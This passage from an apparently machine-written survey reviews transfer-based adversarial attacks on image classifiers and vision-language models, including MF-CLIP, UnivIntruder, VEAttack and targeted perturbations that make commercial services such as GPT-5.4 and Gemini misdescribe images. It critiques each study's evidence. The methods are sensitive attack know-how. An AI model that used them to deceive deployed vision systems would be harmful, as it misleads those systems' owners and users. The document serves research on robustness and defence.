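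The surrogate attack succeeded on 17.3% and 17.8% of images against two adversarially trained CIFAR-100 victims, compared with 11.1% and 12.9% for FGSM. Each victim had a clean accuracy of about 47%. These tests used only CIFAR-10 as a source.

### Three waves in place of a network

The surrogate produced nearly the same texture for every image. When Qin and colleagues added the perturbation made for one CIFAR-100 image to other images, average success fell only from 80.5% to 78.7%. A frequency analysis showed that each perturbation consisted mainly of three sine waves, one in each colour channel.

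They then discarded the network and optimised the waves themselves. The perturbation in each channel is

sin(a·X + b·Y + c),

where X and Y are a pixel's coordinates. The numbers a and b set the wave's direction and frequency, and c shifts it sideways. The attack keeps only the sign of the wave, so it produces stripes in which pixel values go up or down by ε. The attacker tunes nine numbers in total on the source models. As the last column of the table shows, these nine numbers worked about as well as the trained network, and better on the bird species.

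Zhang and colleagues also arrived at a regular, repeating texture by drawing circles. AdvEncoder's high-frequency term rewards fine texture too, though AdvEncoder has access to the victim's encoder. These results suggest that many image classifiers share a weakness that depends little on their classes. An attacker who exploits it may not need a surrogate for the particular victim, at least with a perturbation budget of about 15/255.

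### Why plain CLIP is a weak substitute

Attackers who want something more specific than stripes can use CLIP, which was trained to match images with text on 400 million pairs. In the MF-CLIP experiments, attacks on CLIP transferred worse than attacks on an ImageNet classifier with the same ResNet-50 architecture, even though CLIP was trained on far more kinds of images.

The paper's explanation concerns CLIP's margins. If f stands for an image's features and t_c for those of class c's name, the margin of the correct class y over class j is

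cos(f, t_y) − cos(f, t_j).

CLIP is trained to tell apart descriptions of every kind of subject, so its training does little to push two breeds of terrier far apart. A small perturbation can therefore make CLIP mistake one breed for the other, but the same perturbation may have no effect on a victim that separates them widely. As evidence, the paper shows a two-dimensional plot of CLIP's features for 37 breeds of cats and dogs, in which cats and dogs form separate groups and the breeds within each group lie close together. This evidence is weak because t-SNE, which produced the plot, does not reliably preserve distances.

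### What the fine-tuning changes

MF-CLIP adds a linear head to CLIP's image encoder and trains both on the victim's classes. Let α_c be the angle between an image's features and the weight vector of class c. An ordinary loss would score the correct class by cos α_y, but MF-CLIP uses

cos(α_y + m), with m = 0.15.

The extra angle is about 8.6 degrees. If the features are 60 degrees from the correct weight vector, this lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.36. The encoder has to compensate by moving the features closer to the correct class and further from the others, which widens the margins. The attacker then trains a generator to perturb images so that they raise the fine-tuned model's loss.

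Both stages need class labels. The images in the experiments came from the test set of the victim's dataset and included the images the attacker wanted to change. The paper justifies the name "no-box" by the lack of overlap between these images and the victim's training images. But both sets had the same source and classes, so the attacker knew much more about the training data than the paper's threat model implies.

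The experiments covered seven datasets, including flowers, cars, food and satellite images, at a budget of 16/255. Attack success is the fall in the victim's accuracy, in percentage points, and the next table gives the published averages.

| Victim | Ordinary: best earlier attack | Ordinary: MF-CLIP | Adversarially trained: best earlier attack | Adversarially trained: MF-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
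| EfficientNet-B0 | 41.68 | 53.59 | 3.32 | 13.52 |
| RegNetX-1.6GF | 41.83 | 59.43 | 4.64 | 14.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 38.31 | 54.49 | 4.23 | 12.26 |

The average gain over the best earlier attack is 15.23 points on ordinary victims and 9.52 on adversarially trained ones. The paper gives neither the victims' clean accuracies nor a random-noise control, so these drops in accuracy can't be converted into shares of correct answers lost. On ImageNet, MF-CLIP lowered the accuracy of the same three architectures by 57 to 60 points. It lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by 24.92 points, while the best of four other attacks lowered it by 9.80.

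The results for adversarially trained victims depend heavily on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. MF-CLIP lowered the EfficientNet's accuracy by 55.85 points on EuroSAT, but by an average of only 6.5 points on the other six datasets. Several earlier attacks appeared to raise this victim's EuroSAT accuracy by more than 30 points, so it must have been unusually bad at classifying clean satellite images, which makes its clean accuracy a poor baseline for judging an attack. The best earlier average for this victim, a fall of 3.32 points, may also contain a sign error, because it includes a fall of 37.72 points on EuroSAT, where every other earlier attack has a negative value, meaning that accuracy rose.

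### Images, margins or generator

Part of MF-CLIP's advantage comes from having images from the victim's task, since most of the earlier attacks used an ImageNet classifier and had none. With only a tenth of the flower images, fewer than two per class, the attack lowered accuracy by 21 to 30 points, compared with 47 to 61 with all of them. That was still more than any earlier attack achieved on the same victims.

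In a fairer comparison, the earlier attacks used a fine-tuned CLIP as their substitute. The average fall caused by DeCowA, which warps images during the attack, rose from 20.5 to 26.4 points, compared with 55.8 for MF-CLIP. The paper attributes the difference to its margin-based fine-tuning. But if DeCowA used the same fine-tuned model, the difference must come from MF-CLIP's generator. If DeCowA used a version without the margin, the comparison changed both the margin and the generator. Running the generator on CLIP fine-tuned with and without the margin would show whether the margin is responsible.

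### Foundation models against unrelated victims

A public foundation model is an obvious substitute for a victim built from it. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) studies this case for video. The attacker uses the public model to perturb videos, without knowing the victim's task or having any of its data. However, the victim starts from the public model's weights or shares some of them, a link the attacker would not have with an unrelated victim.

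Xu and colleagues use CLIP, with its weights unchanged, to attack unrelated classifiers. Their attacker wants a single perturbation that makes the victim assign as many images as possible to one chosen class, such as "hen". The attacker knows the names of all the victim's classes and has a public dataset. For ImageNet victims, that dataset was the larger ImageNet-21K collection, from which Xu and colleagues removed all the victim's classes.

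The class names replace the head. Let E_I and E_T be CLIP's image and text encoders. For a public image x with its own label s, the attack compares two directions:

E_I(x′) − E_I(x) and E_T(c) − E_T(s).

The attack scores each class c by the cosine between two changes: the change that the perturbation makes to the image's features, and the change from the image's own label to class c. The attacker adjusts the perturbation to raise the chosen class's score relative to all the others. Using the change in the features rather than the features themselves removes peculiarities that many of the public images share, such as a blue tint. The attack also rotates, shifts, scales and partly covers the images at random, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact positions.

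At 32/255, this perturbation caused ImageNet classifiers to assign 69.7% of images to the chosen class, hen, on average across seven model families. The clean accuracies that Xu and colleagues report for ImageNet victims range from 70% to 76%. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on about 96% of images at 32/255 and 71.1% at 16/255. Random noise is less of a concern here than in untargeted attacks, because there is no reason to expect it to push images toward one particular class. Before the attack, the victims classified at most 0.2% of ImageNet images as hens.

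Results from older targeted attacks confirmed that CLIP is a poor substitute when used in the ordinary way. Replacing an ImageNet ResNet-50 with CLIP reduced the success rate of FFT from 65.3% to 11.2%, and that of C-GNC, which trains a generator, from 66.9% to 28.2%.

UnivIntruder succeeded without changing CLIP's margins, so they can't be the only source of the weakness. Its success rate on ImageNet fell to between 0.4% and 11.5% without the random transformations, and to between 13.6% and 25.0% when the attacker used only the chosen class's name. CLIP's features evidently contain the distinctions the attack needs, but a simple attack doesn't use them well. The method also worked with two other public models that match images with text, reaching 65.0% with ImageBind and 51.5% with SigLIP.

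Class names are a much weaker requirement than labeled images, but they still reveal the victim's task. Xu and colleagues state their requirement openly, but *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* warns that many universal attacks rely on the victim's training data or number of classes without acknowledging it, and that this inflates their reported transfer.

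## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

UnivIntruder and MF-CLIP both use CLIP, but they differ in method, images and knowledge of the victim's classes, so comparing their success rates can't show how much each difference matters. Most papers that propose a single attack have the same problem. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) complain in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that research on transfer has no standard criteria for evaluating attacks. To find out how much a piece of knowledge helps, researchers have to keep the attack the same, withhold that knowledge and measure how much weaker the attack becomes.

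### How the owner built the victim

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) varied what the attacker knew about the choices an owner makes when turning a public encoder into a classifier. They took 21 public encoders trained on unlabeled images, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to two vision transformers. From each encoder they trained classifiers for four tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Oxford Pets (37 breeds of cats and dogs) and Oxford Flowers (102 kinds of flower). They either froze the encoder or retrained it along with the head, and gave the head either one layer or three.

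That makes 16 classifiers per encoder, or 336 in all. The paper's total is 352, which probably includes 16 more from an extra experiment with one encoder.

Each classifier served in turn as the victim, with the other 15 from the same encoder as surrogates. This gives about 5,000 pairs of victim and surrogate. The paper reports about 20,000 comparisons, apparently because it counts several attacks on each pair. A surrogate that differs from the victim only in the depth of its head represents an attacker who knows everything about the victim's construction except that depth. A surrogate that also differs in task and in whether the encoder stayed frozen represents an attacker who knows only the encoder.

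Arakelyan and colleagues compared PGD through these surrogates with white-box PGD on the victim and with the Square attack, which makes random changes and uses the victim's outputs to decide which to keep. They also tried a "backbone attack", which has the public encoder but no head and uses PGD to raise

1 − cos(f(x′), f(x)).

This is the same objective as in Pulfer and colleagues' attack without centring. The attack can start from a random point, where the gradient isn't zero, which avoids the flaw in SLADV's description.

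The success rate is the share of all test images that the victim misclassifies under attack, including those it misclassifies without the attack. Subtracting one attack's rate from another's on the same victim mostly cancels these errors, so the differences are more reliable than the rates themselves. The paper gives no numerical ε, clean accuracies or random-noise control.

### What the attacker loses

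Attacks fell furthest short of white-box PGD when the attacker didn't know whether the owner had retrained the encoder. Not knowing the task had a smaller effect, and not knowing the depth of the head had the smallest. The ranking was the same for targeted and untargeted attacks. Arakelyan (2024), whose thesis *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* includes the study, adds that the other attack types gave consistent results. The small effect of the head's depth fits the Jacobian argument that different heads on one encoder can have similar pixel gradients.

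The large effect of the training mode probably comes from the encoder's weights. If the victim's encoder is frozen, a surrogate trained in the same mode has the same encoder, while a surrogate trained in the other mode has an altered copy. But an attacker who doesn't know the mode can still use the public encoder unchanged, which will match the victim's if the owner also froze it.

This may also explain why the backbone attack did more damage than almost all the surrogate attacks. The backbone attack always uses the public encoder unchanged, while half of the surrogates use a retrained encoder. The result therefore doesn't show that attacking without a head works better than attacking with a surrogate head on the same frozen encoder. In *Headless Horseman*, attacks with and without a trained surrogate head were about equally strong.

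The backbone attack also beat the Square attack by a wide margin, but the Square attack had only ten queries per image. Arakelyan and colleagues themselves say that query-based attacks usually use 1,000 to 100,000.

### Frozen and retrained encoders

Surrogate attacks came close to white-box PGD when the victim's encoder was frozen, but were much weaker when the owner had retrained it. In the retrained case, knowing more about the victim hardly helped. A plausible reason is that separate training runs can change the same encoder in different ways, so an attacker who knows the victim's task and head depth still doesn't know the change E that the owner's training made to the Jacobian.

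The paper describes the backbone attack as highly effective against both kinds of victim, but Pulfer and colleagues' attack largely failed after full fine-tuning on ImageNet. The amount of retraining may partly explain the disagreement, because ImageNet is far larger than the four collections in this study. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 50,000 training images each, and the pet and flower collections have a few thousand at most.

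But this doesn't explain why the surrogate attacks were weak against the same retrained victims. Half of the surrogates have a frozen encoder, so their gradients pass through the same public weights as the backbone attack's. The remaining difference is the loss, which would mean that using a surrogate head weakened the attack. Pulfer and colleagues saw no such effect on their fine-tuned victims.

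The paper's success rates for individual encoders are another reason for caution. The table averages them over two groups.

| Encoders | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained to add colour to grey images | 89.0% | 98.5% | 25.4% | 50.0% |
| The other sixteen | 54.3% | 74.2% | 30.0% | 46.5% |

Random guessing gives an error rate of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100. The error rates in the first row are so close to these that some of the victims may have been guessing even before the attack. The flower and pet figures are odd in a different way, because guessing would give error rates of 99% and 97%. Three of the five colour encoders also have the same rate on flowers, 24.91%, which would be a strange coincidence for different networks. The paper doesn't explain these values.

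### How far the victim's output moves

Arakelyan and colleagues also measured how much each attack changed the probabilities the victim gives to all its classes. Let p be the output for the clean image, q the output for the attacked image and m their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p_c · log₂(p_c/m_c) + ½ Σ q_c · log₂(q_c/m_c).

The divergence between the two outputs is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no class has a positive probability in both. On average, backbone attacks caused a larger divergence than white-box attacks, and so did some surrogate attacks by attackers who didn't know the victim's task or the depth of its head.

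A larger divergence doesn't mean more wrong answers. If a two-class victim's probabilities go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, its answer changes but the divergence is only 0.0003. If they go from 55% and 45% to 100% and 0%, the answer stays the same and the divergence is 0.27.

Images that the victim already misclassified may explain part of the finding. White-box PGD raises the loss for the correct label, an objective that does little to favor changing an answer that is already confidently wrong. The backbone attack moves the features away from their original values regardless of the victim's answer. It would therefore cause a larger average divergence than PGD on victims that make many errors on clean images, even if it created no more new errors.

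Arakelyan and colleagues also analyzed the entropy of the victim's output, which measures how uncertain that output is. They used the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Under attack, it was 1,184 for the victim's task and 1,239 for the victim's training mode, but only 5.0 and 0.5 for the surrogate's. These figures show only that different victims react differently. They interpret them as evidence that the attacker's knowledge matters, but knowledge in this study means a match between surrogate and victim, which the analysis doesn't test.

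### The encoder compared with everything else

Arakelyan and colleagues next asked whether it helps an attacker more to have the encoder's weights or to know everything about the victim except its weights. They trained two sets of classifiers from the same ResNet-50 encoder, one to serve as victims and the other as surrogates. The two sets had the same tasks, training modes and head depths but different batch sizes. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as the surrogates, so they conclude that having the encoder is as useful as knowing everything else about the victim.

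The experiment as described doesn't support that conclusion, because both sets started from the same public encoder. When the owner froze the encoder, only the heads differed, so the surrogate attacker had the victim's exact encoder as well as the other facts. The result instead supports the conclusion that the victim's training images, labels and head design add little for an attacker who already has the encoder.

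### Shared images and shared classes

Without the encoder, an attacker depends much more on data. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) points out that most transfer experiments train the surrogate on the victim's own training set. In its more realistic example, a hospital uses a private model to judge pain from patients' faces. Someone seeking drugs could collect similar pictures but would not know the hospital's images or its exact pain categories, and could not query the model.

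Richards and colleagues trained the surrogate and the victim separately, with the same architecture. Each model learned half of a dataset's classes from half of its images, so on CIFAR-100 each learned 50 classes. The researchers then varied how many classes the models shared and what percentage of the training images within those classes they shared, while keeping the total number of training images constant.

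Success here is the fall in the victim's accuracy, in percentage points, on test images from the shared classes. The attack was PGD with up to 1,000 steps and a budget of 0.3. As with SLADV, the scale is unclear, so the budget could be 76.5/255 or roughly 19/255. The paper reports neither clean accuracies nor a random-noise control. Even with this budget, accuracy on Mini-ImageNet (small photographs in 100 classes) fell by only 35 points when the models shared half of the classes and 75% of the images in them, and it fell by less in all the neighbouring settings.

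The table shows how success correlated with each kind of overlap. A value of 1 would mean that success rises linearly with overlap, and −1 that it falls linearly.

| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Sharing images clearly helped the attack on the two datasets with 100 classes, but on CIFAR-10 the attack tended to do better with fewer shared images. Sharing classes helped on every dataset except CIFAR-100. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the negative values.

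The design of these experiments makes the results hard to interpret when the models share few classes. The models can share images only within shared classes, so if they share two of 50 classes, even "100% shared images" covers only about 4% of each training set. The test images then come from just those two classes, and the result depends on which two were randomly chosen. This probably explains much of why results varied more between runs when the models shared fewer classes. That variation matters to an attacker who has only one chance, because a single attempt may do much worse than the average.

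### Hiding the surrogate's classes

An ordinary attack on a surrogate can make the easiest change, such as pushing a terrier towards a similar breed. If the victim has no class for that breed, the perturbation may have no effect. Richards and colleagues' masked PGD tries to prevent this. At each step, it multiplies the surrogate's class scores by a random mask that sets some of them to zero and computes a perturbation. It does this with 100 masks and averages the results, so the perturbation can't depend on any single class.

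Setting a class's score to zero doesn't remove the class, and it makes an unlikely class more prominent. A class with a score of −4 contributes e⁻⁴, or 0.018, to the sum from which the model calculates its probabilities. With a masked score of 0, it contributes 1, about 55 times as much. The mask still varies the gradients at random, which may be enough to keep the attack from relying on one class, but it is a poor simulation of a victim that lacks the class. Setting the score to a very large negative number would simulate that victim more closely.

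With masked PGD, the number of shared classes made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, but attacks succeeded more often as the proportion of shared images rose. A single, incomplete run on ImageNet showed the same general pattern. Richards and colleagues suggest that an attacker can therefore test one unfavourable case, with few shared classes and no shared images, and use the result as a lower bound. This bound is an empirical estimate, not a guarantee, and the attacker also has to build a stand-in for the victim from data that may differ from the victim's in other ways.

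With 250 steps and 100 masks, the method requires 25,000 gradient calculations per image. (The paper gives 250,000, which seems to be a mistake.) The masked experiments took about 3,700 hours on graphics processors.

### When both models are hardened

Richards and colleagues repeated the Mini-ImageNet experiment with adversarial training for both the surrogate and the victim. Adversarially trained victims were up to 5.9 points less accurate under attack than ordinary ones, although the researchers had expected the training to help them. The gap was smallest when surrogate and victim had everything in common, and grew as they shared fewer classes (a correlation of −0.55). The number of shared images made almost no difference.

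The paper concludes that adversarial training can help the attacker. But by its own measure of success, the drop in the victim's accuracy, the attacks became weaker. Both can be true if adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs. For example, suppose an attack reduces an ordinary victim's accuracy from 70% to 45% and an adversarially trained victim's from 55% to 41%. The adversarially trained victim loses 14 points instead of 25, but it is less accurate under attack, so an owner who cares only about correct answers under attack would be worse off with it.

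Richards and colleagues suspect that adversarial training overfits to the classes and images used in training, and so gives little protection against perturbations from a surrogate with other classes. The experiment can't confirm this, because it used adversarial training on both the surrogate and the victim. Adversarial training might make the surrogate's perturbations transfer better, which would also lower the victim's accuracy. Using it on only one model at a time would separate the two effects.

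### No classes in common

A targeted attack seems to require a surrogate trained on the target class. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues tested surrogates that had no class in common with the victim. They grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones, such as "big cat" and "beetle", then trained the attacker's models on 15 and the victims on the other 15. In the easier test, both sides had some dog, cat and vehicle classes. In the harder one, the attacker had all the dog classes and the victim had all the cat and road vehicle classes.

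To make the victim classify an image as "snake", the attacker pushes the image towards a related class from their own label set, such as "lizard". Inkawhich and colleagues found these pairs by passing the attacker's clean images through the victim and recording its predictions. If the victim classifies most lizards as snakes, "lizard" can stand in for "snake". Because the attack uses the victim's outputs, it is not a no-box attack, although it needs only the predicted labels for clean images. Many of the pairs are intuitive and stayed much the same across victim architectures, so Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that an attacker could guess them, but they didn't test this.

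They compared two ways of imitating the related class. An output attack raises the surrogate's probability for that class. A feature-layer attack trains small classifiers on several inner layers and raises the probability they assign to that class, much as Rossolini and colleagues later did on edge devices. They used two surrogates at once and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The six victims had a clean accuracy of 95.5% to 96.8% in the easier test and 93.6% to 95.3% in the harder one. They attacked only images that the victim classified correctly. The table gives averages over the victims.

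| Test | Related class → chosen class | Output attack: any error | Output attack: chosen class | Feature-layer attack: any error | Feature-layer attack: chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Small vehicle → large vehicle | 26.3% | 6.2% | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Easier | Lizard → snake | 31.6% | 12.3% | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Easier | Boat → large vehicle | 25.2% | 1.1% | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| Harder | Train → large vehicle | 29.5% | 8.1% | 60.8% | 44.8% |
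| Harder | Insect → spider | 28.2% | 7.0% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| Harder | Fruit → fungus | 25.5% | 2.2% | 51.7% | 5.6% |

Across all the pairs tested, the feature-layer attack produced the chosen class on 32.5% of images in the easier test and 21.1% in the harder one, compared with 7.3% and 5.2% for the output attack. The study has no random-noise control. However, the output attack had the same perturbation budget and caused errors on only 24% to 32% of images for every pair, so the size of the perturbation does not explain most of the feature-layer attack's errors.

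A strong match between classes wasn't enough for an attack to succeed. The victims often classified boats as large vehicles, but pushing images towards "boat" almost never made them answer "large vehicle". A classifier has to choose one of its classes for every image, so it may put boats with large vehicles only because no other class is closer, without using the same features to recognise both.

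In a larger test, the surrogates were ImageNet classifiers and the victims recognised 365 kinds of place. Inkawhich and colleagues targeted eight classes that the surrogates and victims shared, such as "fountain", and twelve that only resembled a surrogate class, such as "campsite", which they imitated with "mountain tent". The average targeted success rate was 43.7% for the shared classes and 26.4% for the others. Sharing the class helped, though the two groups also differ in how easy their classes are to imitate. UnivIntruder later removed the need for queries by using CLIP and the names of the victim's classes.

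### Where the three studies disagree

The effect of a shared label set depends on the attack and the dataset. Sharing labels helped the targeted attacks on place recognisers, but on CIFAR-100 Richards and colleagues' untargeted attacks did slightly better with fewer shared classes. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, so the attacker needs less knowledge of the victim's classes.

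The studies also define missing data differently. When Arakelyan and colleagues withhold the victim's task, the surrogate has both the wrong images and the wrong classes, so their second-place ranking can't be attributed to either one alone. Richards and colleagues vary the two separately, but their results differ between datasets.

None of the three studies measures how much an attacker gains from having the victim's encoder. All the surrogates in the 2025 study come from the victim's public encoder, and none of the attackers in the two older studies has the victim's encoder. The closest direct comparison is Pulfer and colleagues' test with iBOT and DINOv2, in which using the wrong encoder weakened the attack by at least 39 points. Labels strengthened the no-box attacks of 2020 by only 14 points. The victims and budgets differ, but the comparison suggests that lacking the encoder hurts an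 attacker more than lacking labels.

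## Tests on commercial services and vision-language models

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the victim models and ran most of them on their own computers. When they test a commercial service, they submit an image and see only the answer. They don't know which encoder the service uses or how it changes the image before encoding it.

### A celebrity recogniser in 2020

Li and colleagues tested their face substitutes, each trained on ten photographs, against Clarifai's celebrity recognition service. The attack lowered the service's accuracy from 100% on clean photographs to 33.67% at a perturbation budget of 20.4/255 and 15.40% at 25.5/255. Perturbations made on ArcFace, a face recogniser trained on millions of images, lowered it to 21.85% and 14.29%. ArcFace's advantage was almost 12 points at the smaller budget but only about one point at the larger.

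Li and colleagues sampled 2,110 photographs of more than 400 people for their face experiments, but don't say how many they sent to Clarifai. They also don't explain the perfect accuracy on clean photographs, which would follow if they kept only photographs that the service had recognised. The test has no random-noise control, and an error means only that the service failed to name the right person.

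This result is weak evidence about the services people use now. It covers one task on one service. Li and colleagues didn't know which model the service used, and its owner may have replaced that model since. A celebrity recogniser also picks a name from a fixed list, whereas many current services describe images and answer questions about them in free text.

### A language model as the hidden head

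These newer services use vision-language models. An encoder f turns the image x into features, a small projector M converts the features into a form that a language model can read, and the language model L writes an answer to the user's text t:

y = L(M(f(x)), t).

If an attacker has only a vision-language model's encoder, the hidden head consists of the projector and the language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) reports attacks on four open models in which the encoder has between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters.

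*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied victims that use the same encoder as the attacker, a public version of CLIP. The attack needs no labels, text or knowledge of the task. Like Pulfer and colleagues' attack without centring, it uses PGD to minimise the cosine similarity between an image's clean and perturbed patch features. Many earlier attacks on CLIP targeted the class token instead, but the victim's language model usually receives only the patch features, so those attacks affect it only if they also change those features.

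Mei and colleagues support this choice with a calculation. They estimate that an attack that moves the class token by a given amount moves the patch features by at most about 3/√n times as much, where n is the number of patches. For 256 patches, that is 0.19. They assume that the encoder spreads its attention almost evenly over the patches, and they round a weight norm that they measured as 1.23 down to 1. With the measured value, their formula gives about 0.25. Their experiment, which attacks LLaVA-1.5-7B and scores its captions with CIDEr, is more convincing.

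| Features under attack | Caption score, ε = 2/255 | Caption score, ε = 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, ε = 2/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Class token | 43.6 | 25.5 | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| Class token and patches | 22.0 | 10.5 | 46.4% | 42.0% |
| Patches | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9% | 38.4% |

The choice of loss mattered as much as the choice of features. At 4/255, maximising the ordinary distance between the patch features left the caption score at 39.6, while minimising their cosine similarity left it at 7.1. Mei and colleagues suggest that an attack can increase the distance by changing a few features by a large amount, which does little harm if the projector is insensitive to those features. Lowering the cosine requires changing the overall direction.

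They also prove that a change in the patch features must reach the language model if the projector is a single matrix. The projector's output then changes by at least the change in the features times the matrix's smallest singular value, which they measured as about 0.6. LLaVA-1.5's projector has two layers with a nonlinear function between them, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it. Like the earlier theorems on linear heads, the proof also doesn't show that the answer will change.

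### Captions and answers under VEAttack

The next table gives averages over three victims, LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes and OpenFlamingo-9B. Mei and colleagues attacked 500 images per dataset.

| Task | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Relative fall at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Flickr30k captions, CIDEr | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| TextVQA, accuracy | 33.3% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 75.7% |
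| VQAv2, accuracy | 66.2% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 45.2% |

The 75.7% fall in question answering reported in the abstract is for TextVQA, and the fall on VQAv2 was much smaller. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference between captioning and VQAv2 to the language model giving slightly less attention to the image when answering questions (0.08 on average) than when writing captions (0.10). Guessing probably matters too, since many VQAv2 questions have yes or no answers, while TextVQA asks about writing in the picture.

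Full access to the victim model would have helped the attacker only a little. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the strongest attack through the whole model lowered the COCO caption score to 3.1, while VEAttack lowered it to 7.1 and another standard attack only to 13.1. Adding the language model's inner representations to VEAttack's loss changed the score from 7.1 to 7.3 on COCO and from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30k, and took almost four times as long. Using the true head for the wrong task worked much worse than not using it at all. Perturbations computed from VQAv2 answers left the caption score at 58.5. Feature attacks on image-only encoders had shown the same pattern with a segmentation head.

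Mei and colleagues ran no random-noise control. But the weaker attacks in their comparisons had the same perturbation budgets as VEAttack and left caption scores several times as high, so the size of the perturbation can't explain VEAttack's results.

### Steering the description towards a chosen picture

In Zini, Addad and Kapusta's study, published in August 2026, the attacker also has each victim's own encoder, but wants the model to describe a chosen target picture instead of the one it is shown. In one example, the model answers "an ambulance" when shown a photograph of a military tank. The target picture serves as a guide image, as in the 2018 attack on transfer learning, so the attacker can't specify the goal as a sentence.

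Zini and colleagues randomly paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with others as targets. Each victim model described the altered image in one sentence, and a separate language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged whether this sentence and a description of the target picture had the same main idea, object or action. The untargeted version, which pushes the features away from the original ones, succeeded if the judge found that the description differed from that of the original picture. The table gives success rates averaged over four runs.

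| Victim | Targeted, ε = 12.75/255 | Targeted, ε = 25.5/255 | Targeted, ε = 51/255 | Untargeted, ε = 12.75/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The untargeted attack changed Phi-3.5-Vision's description in 93% of cases, so its encoder isn't hard to disturb, though Zini and colleagues call the model highly robust to the targeted attack. The targeted success rate is 2% and doesn't rise with the budget. It may only reflect how often the judge finds two unrelated descriptions similar, which the study doesn't measure.

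The untargeted rates also lack a baseline, because the study doesn't report how often the judge would count two different descriptions of the same scene as a success. It also has no random-noise control, which matters because even its smallest perturbation budget is three times VEAttack's larger one. Still, the difference between the targeted and untargeted rates is too large to be an effect of the judge, so disrupting a description is much easier than replacing it with a chosen one, at least with this attack.

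### Victims with a different or unknown encoder

The victims in the two previous sets of results all shared the attacker's encoder. Mei and colleagues also tested VEAttack on victims with different encoders, where it was much weaker. Perturbations made on the original CLIP at 16/255 lowered MiniGPT-4's caption score from 96.7 to 55.2, but mPLUG-Owl2's only from 132.3 to 124.9 and Qwen-VL's only from 138.5 to 131.2. Further training of the same encoder could also almost stop the attack. When LLaVA-1.5 used FARE, a version of CLIP trained further on adversarial examples, perturbations made on the original CLIP at 8/255 lowered the score only from 102.4 to 100.4.

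The attack transferred better in the other direction. Perturbations made on FARE at 16/255 lowered the scores of MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL to 8.9, 88.0 and 101.4. Mei and colleagues explain that an attack on a hardened encoder succeeds only if it causes large changes in the features, and such changes carry over to other encoders. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder may therefore do better with a hardened surrogate than with an ordinary one.

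*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) investigated why these attacks transfer poorly. It compared the fifth of the patches that were most important in CLIP with the fifth that were most important in LLaVA. The overlap, measured as shared patches divided by all patches in either set, was 0.112. Two random fifths would overlap by about 0.111, so CLIP's attention gave no useful information about which patches LLaVA relied on. Selecting the patches that CLIP connected with a written caption of the image raised the overlap to 0.223.

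Their attack concentrates the perturbation on those patches. With CLIP as the surrogate, it made 55.4% of LLaVA's captions wrong according to a language-model judge, compared with 39.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% for InternVL3, which use other encoders. The best older attack reached 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6% on the same three models. The paper states a budget of 8/255, but its formula applies this as an average over the image. A pixel whose relevance to the caption is three times the average can change by 20.8/255, so the attack has an advantage over methods that keep every pixel within 8/255.

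Zhang, Bai and colleagues then tested three commercial models, using several surrogates at once and random changes to the images during the attack. The share of wrong captions was 80.0% for GPT-4o, 66.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% for GPT-5.4. These rates are higher than those for the open models because the attack was stronger, so they don't show that commercial models are easier to fool. The published comparison has no results for clean or randomly altered images.

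### Targeted tests on services in 2026

The most recent tests are by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack needs no labels. It uses five public models as surrogates and moves an image's features towards those of a target picture, matching both the summary of the whole image and groups of similar patches. Each service described the altered image and the target picture, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions, with a score of at least 0.5 counting as a success. The table gives success rates on 1,000 pairs of pictures at a budget of 16/255. They ran two older methods, AnyAttack and M-Attack, with the same surrogates and budget.

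| Service | AnyAttack | M-Attack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5% | 21.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.4% | 31.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 30.9% | 77.6% |
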